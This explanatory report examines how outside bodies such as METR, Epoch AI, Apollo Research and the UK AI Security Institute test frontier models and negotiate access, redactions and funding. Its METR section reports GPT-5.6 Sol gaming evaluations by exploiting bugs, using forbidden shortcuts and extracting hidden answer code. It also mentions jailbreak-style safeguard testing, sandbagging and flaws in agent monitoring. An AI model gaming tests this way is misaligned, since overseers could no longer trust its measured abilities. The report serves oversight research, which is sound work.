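# How independent capability and risk evaluation bodies influence frontier AI decisions

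## What evaluation bodies do and which decisions they can affect

Evaluation bodies are organisations that measure the capabilities, risks or safeguards of AI models from outside the companies that train them. They include nonprofits, firms and parts of governments. They concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but is far from one today. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the best models. Developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

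Most evaluation bodies have no power to stop a release. They depend on a developer for early access to the model, and usually on that developer or a government to act on what they find.

### Tests, risks and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester pushes it to do its best. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, describes a common format taken from hacking contests, in which evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model can find it. The institute, a British government body known as UK AISI, also has to work to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. This can involve better prompts, extra training on similar tasks, or software that gives the model tools such as internet access. An evaluator who does too little elicitation will report that a model cannot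 do something that a determined user could get it to do.

Safeguard testing examines whether the protections around a model can fail under attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four experts at UK AISI trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refuses, they use their own algorithm.

Judging how dangerous a model is takes a risk assessment, not just these two kinds of test. The assessment considers how likely and how serious a harm is, given the model's capability, its behaviour and the protections in place. For example, a model that can answer questions about a pathogen adds little risk if an internet search answers them equally well. UK AISI therefore runs some studies that compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools.

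Developers publish their rules for acting on such judgements in frontier safety policies, which set out which capabilities trigger which protections. A threshold is the level of capability at which a policy requires stronger protections or a pause. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. METR, a nonprofit evaluation body, helped propose policies of this type, and according to METR's *Careers* page, most major developers have now adopted them.

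The public mostly sees the results in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safety measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a typical example, reports tests under the company's safety policy and finds the model no more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts on aims nobody intended), so part of the case for Opus 5 rests on that earlier judgement.

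### Origins in 2023

The practice took shape when a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team later became METR, and its account of the work is dated 17 March 2023. ARC had only early versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI launched, and could not train the model further to draw out its abilities. OpenAI's system card acknowledged that ARC would need the launched version and the ability to train it further before anyone could reliably judge its risks. The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody had formally agreed that their results would inform the decision to deploy.

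The findings seem to have held up better than the testers feared. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told podcast host Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that the team had forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought it couldn't. The number of such surprises was at the low end of the forecast.

Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain set up what was then the AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which outsiders can download and run without the developer's permission.

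### Who the evaluators are, who pays them and who reads them

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small contract from the European AI Office and some money from UK AISI. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It writes for the public, governments and companies.

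Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, has a wider remit. It runs its own tests of new models and also tracks computing power, investment and economic effects. In *Making sense of AI*, it describes its aim as informing decisions from a neutral standpoint. Its largest listed donor is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Unlike METR, Epoch AI also accepts paid work from developers, and it discloses contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including one to build a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI.

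Apollo Research tests frontier models for developers and studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. It began under a nonprofit sponsor and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). Venture investors fund a product arm that builds tools to monitor AI agents, while philanthropy still supports some of the research. The developers who read its work most closely could also become its customers.

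Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The AI Security Institute's *About* page puts its budget at £66 million a year. Its main readers are ministers and officials. In July, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute became part of the department at the centre of government, which brought it closer to them. On 29 November its two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

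The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was renamed CAISSI in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is meant to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies and assesses both foreign and American models.

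International expert panels bring together scientists from many countries to assess published evidence and write reports for governments, which sponsor the work. The panels run no tests of their own. Their best-known publication is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The AI Security Institute used the interim edition to help decide which risks were critical enough to test for.

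### The decisions at stake

Developers make most of the decisions that an evaluation could change. They can release a new model, delay it, restrict it to selected customers or add safeguards first. There is already evidence of outside influence on safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Developers also decide whether to declare that a model has crossed a threshold in their safety policy, which commits them to more expensive protections.

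Outside tests usually come too late to affect a developer's decision to use a model internally. Staff can put the model to work on the company's own code and research before the public sees it, or without ever releasing it. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught several recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. It proposed embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees.

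Evaluation bodies inform governments' decisions about what the law requires. METR gives the European AI Office technical advice on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, but it might publish an estimate of how many developers a proposed rule would cover. Governments also buy AI, and CAISI has an agreement with the agency that handles US federal purchasing to support AI evaluation during procurement, according to NIST.

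### From access to decision

A test can change one of these decisions only if an evaluator gets access to the model, tests it and reports the result, and the report reaches someone with influence who acts on it. Any of these steps can fail. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is a useful example because METR was so open about where the process was weak.

Access is inadequate when the developer offers too little of it, offers it too late, or supplies the wrong version of the model. In this case, access was fairly generous. OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has.

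The test fails when it does not measure what people are worried about. According to Barnes, the designer starts with a story of how something terrible might happen, works out what the model would have to do, and turns those activities into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly, losing some realism at every step. Even a sensible task can give a misleading result. A research engineer from Anthropic once tried a task meant to mark a dangerous level of skill and scored zero after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work.

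Cheating made it hard for METR to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden shortcuts, and its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate varied greatly depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

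| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust, but still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-run trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided. The judgement may well be right, but the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's numbers for its most important conclusion.

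A report fails when the developer can withhold or weaken the part that matters. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says that the review was for confidential material and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But METR also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Elsewhere, reporting often gives too little detail, and system cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them or explaining what they did.

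Readers of even a full and frank report may take "we found nothing alarming" to mean "safe", or rely on a result after the developer has updated the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

An evaluation's findings don't change a decision when the person in charge has already made it, or when the launch date matters more to them than the findings. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol was broadly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to change anything after the evaluation, and METR does not report that it did. When an evaluator and a developer agree, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluation affected the decision.

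### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

METR has objected to being called an auditor, as it often is. It wrote that it had never meant to present its work as an audit or as meaningful oversight, and described its GPT-4 and Claude work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR also said the public should not treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, given OpenAI's rights over the text.

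An evaluator measures something and reports the result. An auditor checks an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, with enough access to give assurance that others can rely on. A regulator makes or enforces binding rules and can penalise those who break them.

Frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025 under the strict definition of Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded a nonprofit to promote such auditing. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, and Fortune (2026) noted that the outside evaluations developers currently use resemble only the lowest. But the same paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach that level, regardless of what METR calls its work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, is more cautious about the label. It excluded auditing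 and regulatory compliance from its report on third-party assessments, and said that such assessments complement a company's internal safety processes without replacing them.

An evaluator can be part of a government without being a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, and it has said that the science is too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer can decline to sign one without breaking any rule.

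## How evaluators get access and who controls what they publish

An outside evaluator signs a contract with the developer before testing an unreleased model. The developer decides what to hand over, and the evaluator usually signs a nondisclosure agreement, so it needs the developer's permission to share what it learns. The contract often also gives the developer a say over the published report. METR's contracts are the easiest to compare because METR states the terms in its reports.

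### What each kind of access can answer

An evaluator who uses a model through an interface like the one customers have can find out what a customer could get it to do. The details of the interface can still affect the test. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, the interface lacked a setting that METR's software could have used, and each step consumed more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). METR raised its limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever used.

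A model that refuses a dangerous request gets the same score as one that cannot carry it out. Testing a version without safeguards lets the evaluator distinguish refusal from inability, and shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. This distinction mattered for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and retrain. METR asked OpenAI to report how often the model refused before and after hostile retraining, and which failures came from refusal and which from inability. OpenAI then published results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

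Reading a model's written reasoning helps an evaluator judge whether a test score reflects the model's real ability. A model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or get the right answer by cheating. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, though it called its evidence weak. Reading the reasoning is useful only if the developer has not trained the model, on purpose or by accident, to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI told METR that there had been no direct training pressure of that kind. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting the main results and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

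Evaluators with access to internal documents can compare a developer's public statements with its internal ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

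Internal data can also show how fast a company is progressing between launches. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied for the assessment published that November: measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa counts the date when most employees could first use a model among the most useful items. That date put models the company never released on the same timeline as released ones.

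Incident records, such as logs of what an AI agent did before and after it broke a rule, can help evaluators investigate whether a behaviour seen in tests also happens in real work, and what caused it. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a July 2026 post on the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might need.

Staff interviews help explain why a number changed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. A benchmark score cannot show which explanation is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews for the assessment and still found no consensus among the staff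 about how much of the speedup came from AI.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and began giving six METR employees access like that of its own staff, including company equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools and ask staff questions as colleagues would. Evaluators who work in the building may come across information that they would not have known to request and that nobody thought to send. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

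An evaluator that gets more of one kind of access may not get another kind. For the November assessment, METR saw an unusual amount of internal data, but it did not request or receive the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

### How deadlines and scope shape the findings

Developers can also limit an evaluator by restricting the scope of its review. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried retraining it for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and invited METR to criticise the method. METR could recommend only additional tests or better ways to elicit the model's capabilities. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The time limit would have ruled out even a highly informative two-month study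 with human volunteers, for example.

OpenAI also defined the attacker as someone with limited resources, which excluded cases such as a biology start-up that retrained the model at great expense and then published the result. METR reviewed how well OpenAI ran a particular set of experiments. It did not consider whether releasing the model was a good idea, so citing its review as an outside endorsement of the release is a misreading.

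Evaluators sometimes narrow their own scope because they lack deep enough access. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did not assess the risk that a model covertly sabotages work inside the company, although it had done so for the earlier GPT-5. METR said a convincing answer might require much closer collaboration with the developer. It also did not assess the model's alignment or its usefulness for biological weapons. The report's finding of low risk assumes that progress stays on trend and covers only two dangers over the following six months: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that survives and spreads without human help.

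Evaluators who review only documents are limited to what those documents contain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), for example, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight.

METR spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It published the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. The models under review were those Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. A review that late can correct the record and influence the next risk report, but it cannot affect how the company used those models in the summer.

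### What METR agreed to in four engagements

The four engagements below all gave METR access that the public did not have. They differ most in how much control the developer had over the resulting text.

| Engagement | What METR received | Developer's power over publication | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | A draft paper, a description of the training data, test transcripts and a meeting with researchers | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text | OpenAI asked for one material edit |
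| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's assurances | OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the text | Approval was a condition of publishing |
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI | No right to approve the public report, but each company could leave silently and could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
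| Anthropic assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, documents and interviews, without use of unreleased models | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could reveal that Anthropic had used this right and whether findings depended on what it removed |

METR's gpt-oss review originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which it did. The passage concerned METR's request for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous, the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence about that recommendation.

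The pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI removed the approval step. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that could be published, and METR wrote the public report on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to comments.

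This independence was weakened because any company could withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies with embarrassing results had the most to gain from leaving, so the published results of such a scheme could make the industry look better than it is.

Developers' control over what evaluators publish has not loosened steadily. METR called the pilot's terms "a meaningful improvement", but a few months later it again needed OpenAI's approval for its text, this time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

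Anthropic promised better terms in the same month. METR's embedded team would publish its own assessments, and Anthropic would have no veto. It could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR could also say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. But under the terms of the assessment METR published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had started that work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

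### The bargaining position of a voluntary evaluator

METR has been unusually open about what it gives up to keep developers cooperating. In the pilot report, it wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety.

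METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in these admissions suggests that it published anything false. Any careful research group might also cut a weak, marginal claim. But the omissions all favoured the companies. Readers could have learned little from the report about which of the four companies was the most careless, although that information might push a company to improve.

The pressure on METR comes from its need for access to developers, not from a need for money. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, but funders cannot give it access inside a developer. If METR turns down a developer's offer, it can still test publicly available models, but it can't see the internal models and data that concern it most.

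Developers also have reasons to keep working with evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Dropping METR after that pledge would be embarrassing, but the pledge does not oblige any company to choose METR. Anthropic already uses two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to several more. An evaluator that asks hard questions therefore risks losing its next contract to one that is easier to work with.

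### What Anthropic removed and what METR may say about it

The redaction right mattered most in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

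In October 2026, METR set out an approach to transparency about redactions. It secures the right to disclose whether a developer has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. This information appears in a summary at the top of the report. For the Anthropic assessment, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

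This improves on the pilot, in which companies removed several interesting supporting details and METR did not mark the gaps. A reader who knows that evidence is missing can discount a conclusion accordingly. Such notices still do not cover material that a developer never put in a document. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

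### METR's own rules of secrecy

METR also restricts what its staff can learn and say. In a description dated February 2026, it listed six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information kept within a small internal group. Its methods, tasks and software are widely available inside the organisation, and METR eventually publishes much of this work. The strictest level covers unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR will test them and which developer supplied them. Only the researchers working on such a model know these facts and can see what the model writes. Even among themselves, they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

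New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them not to bet on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them not to confirm that they lack access to a model, since a listener could then work out which models they can access. They may compare published test results, but outside official communications they should not say, for instance, that no developer is close to a given capability.

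These rules make METR a safer partner for developers, but they also remove an informal way for the public to learn that something was wrong. An outsider cannot infer from a METR employee's silence about a company that METR has seen nothing worrying there.

A developer that gives an evaluator its training data and forecasts relies on the security of a much smaller organisation, and leaks are a real danger. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

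### Confidentiality against public checking

The strongest reason for redaction in the Anthropic case is that METR was trying to find out what makes AI research go faster, and the evidence that best answers this question is probably also the most useful to a competitor. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing that evidence would add to the danger METR was measuring. Anthropic also argues that some safety information could help malicious actors. That is easy to believe of some outside work. In March 2026, METR reported that an employee had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and a full description could have helped someone evade that monitoring.

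Accepting confidentiality can also get evaluators more access. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. Data on unreleased models made a lasting speedup look more plausible than a single jump, and public data alone would have supported that judgement less well. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all.

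Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evidence should be public so that more people can interpret it. In Cotra's view, companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from what they publish, because sharing privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Publication also lets in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from speed than company employees do. Published evidence also lets others judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a company can hire an overly friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

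Cotra's argument and Anthropic's overlap less than they seem to. Cotra mainly wants companies to share how they train models to behave and how they monitor them, while Anthropic says it worries about information that would speed up other developers. Cotra also accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions for intellectual property. They disagree most when the same facts bear on both safety and how fast other developers can progress, as they did in November.

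METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." It wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. The METR team was not unanimous about the main conclusion either. A second group of experts might reach a different answer from the same evidence, so it is hard to defend the secrecy on the grounds that readers can trust METR's reading.

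One compromise is to let an outsider inspect material the public cannot see. METR (2025) compared the full and redacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) applied four criteria to the redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. In those cases METR checked the company's account, but in November the unpublished evidence was METR's own, and no third party had seen it.

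On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to request an unredacted copy of METR's report on the company's AI research and development. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, its head in the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

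Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Anthropic's published reason does not address this argument, because it concerns competitors and a committee of MPs is not one, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Byrne also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and gave Anthropic until 11 December to supply the report in confidence.

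## How evaluators stay credible without campaigning

Anthropic removed most of the important evidence from METR's November assessment, so readers had to decide how far to trust METR. Evaluation bodies often need that kind of trust, and a report that people suspect of bias is easy to ignore. Evaluators try to protect their reputations with rules about who pays them, how they handle conflicts of interest and what they say in public.

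### What makes expert advice usable

Environmental scientists have long had trouble getting decision-makers to use their work. David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to do so are more likely to succeed when they improve the advice's credibility, salience and legitimacy together. Advice is credible when its evidence and reasoning are sound, and salient when it bears on a decision someone has to make. It is legitimate when the people affected believe the process was unbiased and treated their interests fairly.

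An AI evaluation can have one of these qualities without the others. METR's November assessment, for example, was well informed but late. Improving one quality can also damage another. An evaluator that works closely with a developer learns about a model while there is still time to act, but outsiders may then doubt its fairness.

In the 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. drew a different distinction, between issue advocates, who use expertise to argue for one course of action, and honest brokers, who set out the options and their likely consequences and leave the choice to others. Pielke objected to experts who present a preferred policy as if the science required it, not to open advocacy.

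Most AI evaluators answer factual questions, which is a narrower role than honest brokering. METR judged whether GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, but it did not compare the merits of releasing the model, delaying it or adding safeguards. Epoch AI comes closer to Pielke's honest broker because it will point out the consequences of a proposed rule without recommending for or against it.

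An evaluator can put a lot of pressure on a developer without recommending anything, as long as people believe its measurements. If METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol crossed the threshold, OpenAI's own policy would have called for stronger protections or a pause.

### Refusing developers' money or charging for the work

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. The second rule probably costs METR a good deal of money, because these companies employ many well-paid people who are interested in AI safety. Its donors include the Audacious Project (housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict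 of interest it cannot remove.

Free use of models is the main exception. METR uses tokens donated by the companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and a single attempt at a task can use millions of tokens. If a company stopped donating, METR's costs would rise. But METR depends less on free tokens than on access, since its funders could pay for tokens on public models.

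Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive a fair market price, as their counterparts do in larger and older industries, at least until a better system exists. There is a good case for this, since the companies that profit from a model would pay for testing it, and the supply of evaluators could grow with the industry instead of depending on a few foundations.

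Apollo manages the resulting conflicts with four rules. Its pay can't depend on the outcome of the work. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organisation stay out of that evaluation, and Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research. These rules make it hard for a client to buy a particular result, but a disappointed client can still hire someone else next time, which is a concern for any evaluator that depends on fees.

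Epoch AI takes both donations and paid work, and it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its clients. Before taking a job, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects them to do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. That may be sensible financial planning, but it gives an organisation that publishes AI trends a small financial stake in optimism about AI. Because the whole organisation holds that stake, Epoch cannot resolve the conflict by asking one employee to step aside from a project, as Apollo can.

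A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. The argument is that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support a robust system of outside assessment. METR's recent fundraising success suggests that well-known evaluators have enough money, but smaller ones may not. A common fund would weaken the link between a company's payment and its evaluation results. But the industry would still be paying, and it would matter a great deal who chose the evaluators.

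### The FrontierMath dispute

An undisclosed client damaged Epoch AI's credibility. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

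Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this on the discussion site LessWrong, in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed nondisclosure agreements and were not even supposed to email each other about the problems, in case the problems leaked. The contractor thought most people had assumed only Epoch would run the benchmark.

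OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch AI gave slightly different explanations for its silence. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, apologised on LessWrong and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing either who was paying or that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch later said that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true, but Epoch could have told every contributor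 about the sponsorship and told only some of them.

The dispute also raised doubts about the o3 score. Besiroglu described the withheld problems as a way to verify results independently, but Epoch's lead mathematician said this set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet confirmed the 25%. The mathematician personally believed the score was genuine. Besiroglu said there was only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

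Commenters on the post pointed out that a company with the answers can gain an advantage without training on any of the problems. It can run the benchmark on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI denied that the data had guided the development of o3, and nobody in the dispute produced evidence that it had. But other developers did not have this option, so their scores could not be compared with OpenAI's on equal terms.

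In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models." Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing them or by selling access to any company. It also promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and to name the funders when releasing a benchmark. Sevilla wrote that Epoch was considering testing models before release but worried that nondisclosure agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned.

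The new rules did not change the FrontierMath contract. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of problems, called Tier 4, and was again the only AI company with access. Epoch now discloses the funding and exclusive access beside the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Errors on that scale probably distorted the scores more than the funding did, but Epoch lost trust because of the secrecy, and correcting the answers doesn't restore it.

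Epoch has since found a better technical answer to the access problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. A computer checks any proposed solution, and a funder cannot obtain the answer key because none exists. OpenAI is still a client, and in 2026 it paid for work on the checking software.

### Who should choose the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

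Pollution control offers evidence on whether it matters who hires the evaluator. Since 1996, highly polluting industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and many choose and pay a private firm to do it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what would happen if the plants could no longer choose their auditors.

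Under the old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants, randomly assigned each an auditor, and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500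 for the most accurate half.

| Outcome | Under the old system | Effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80% |
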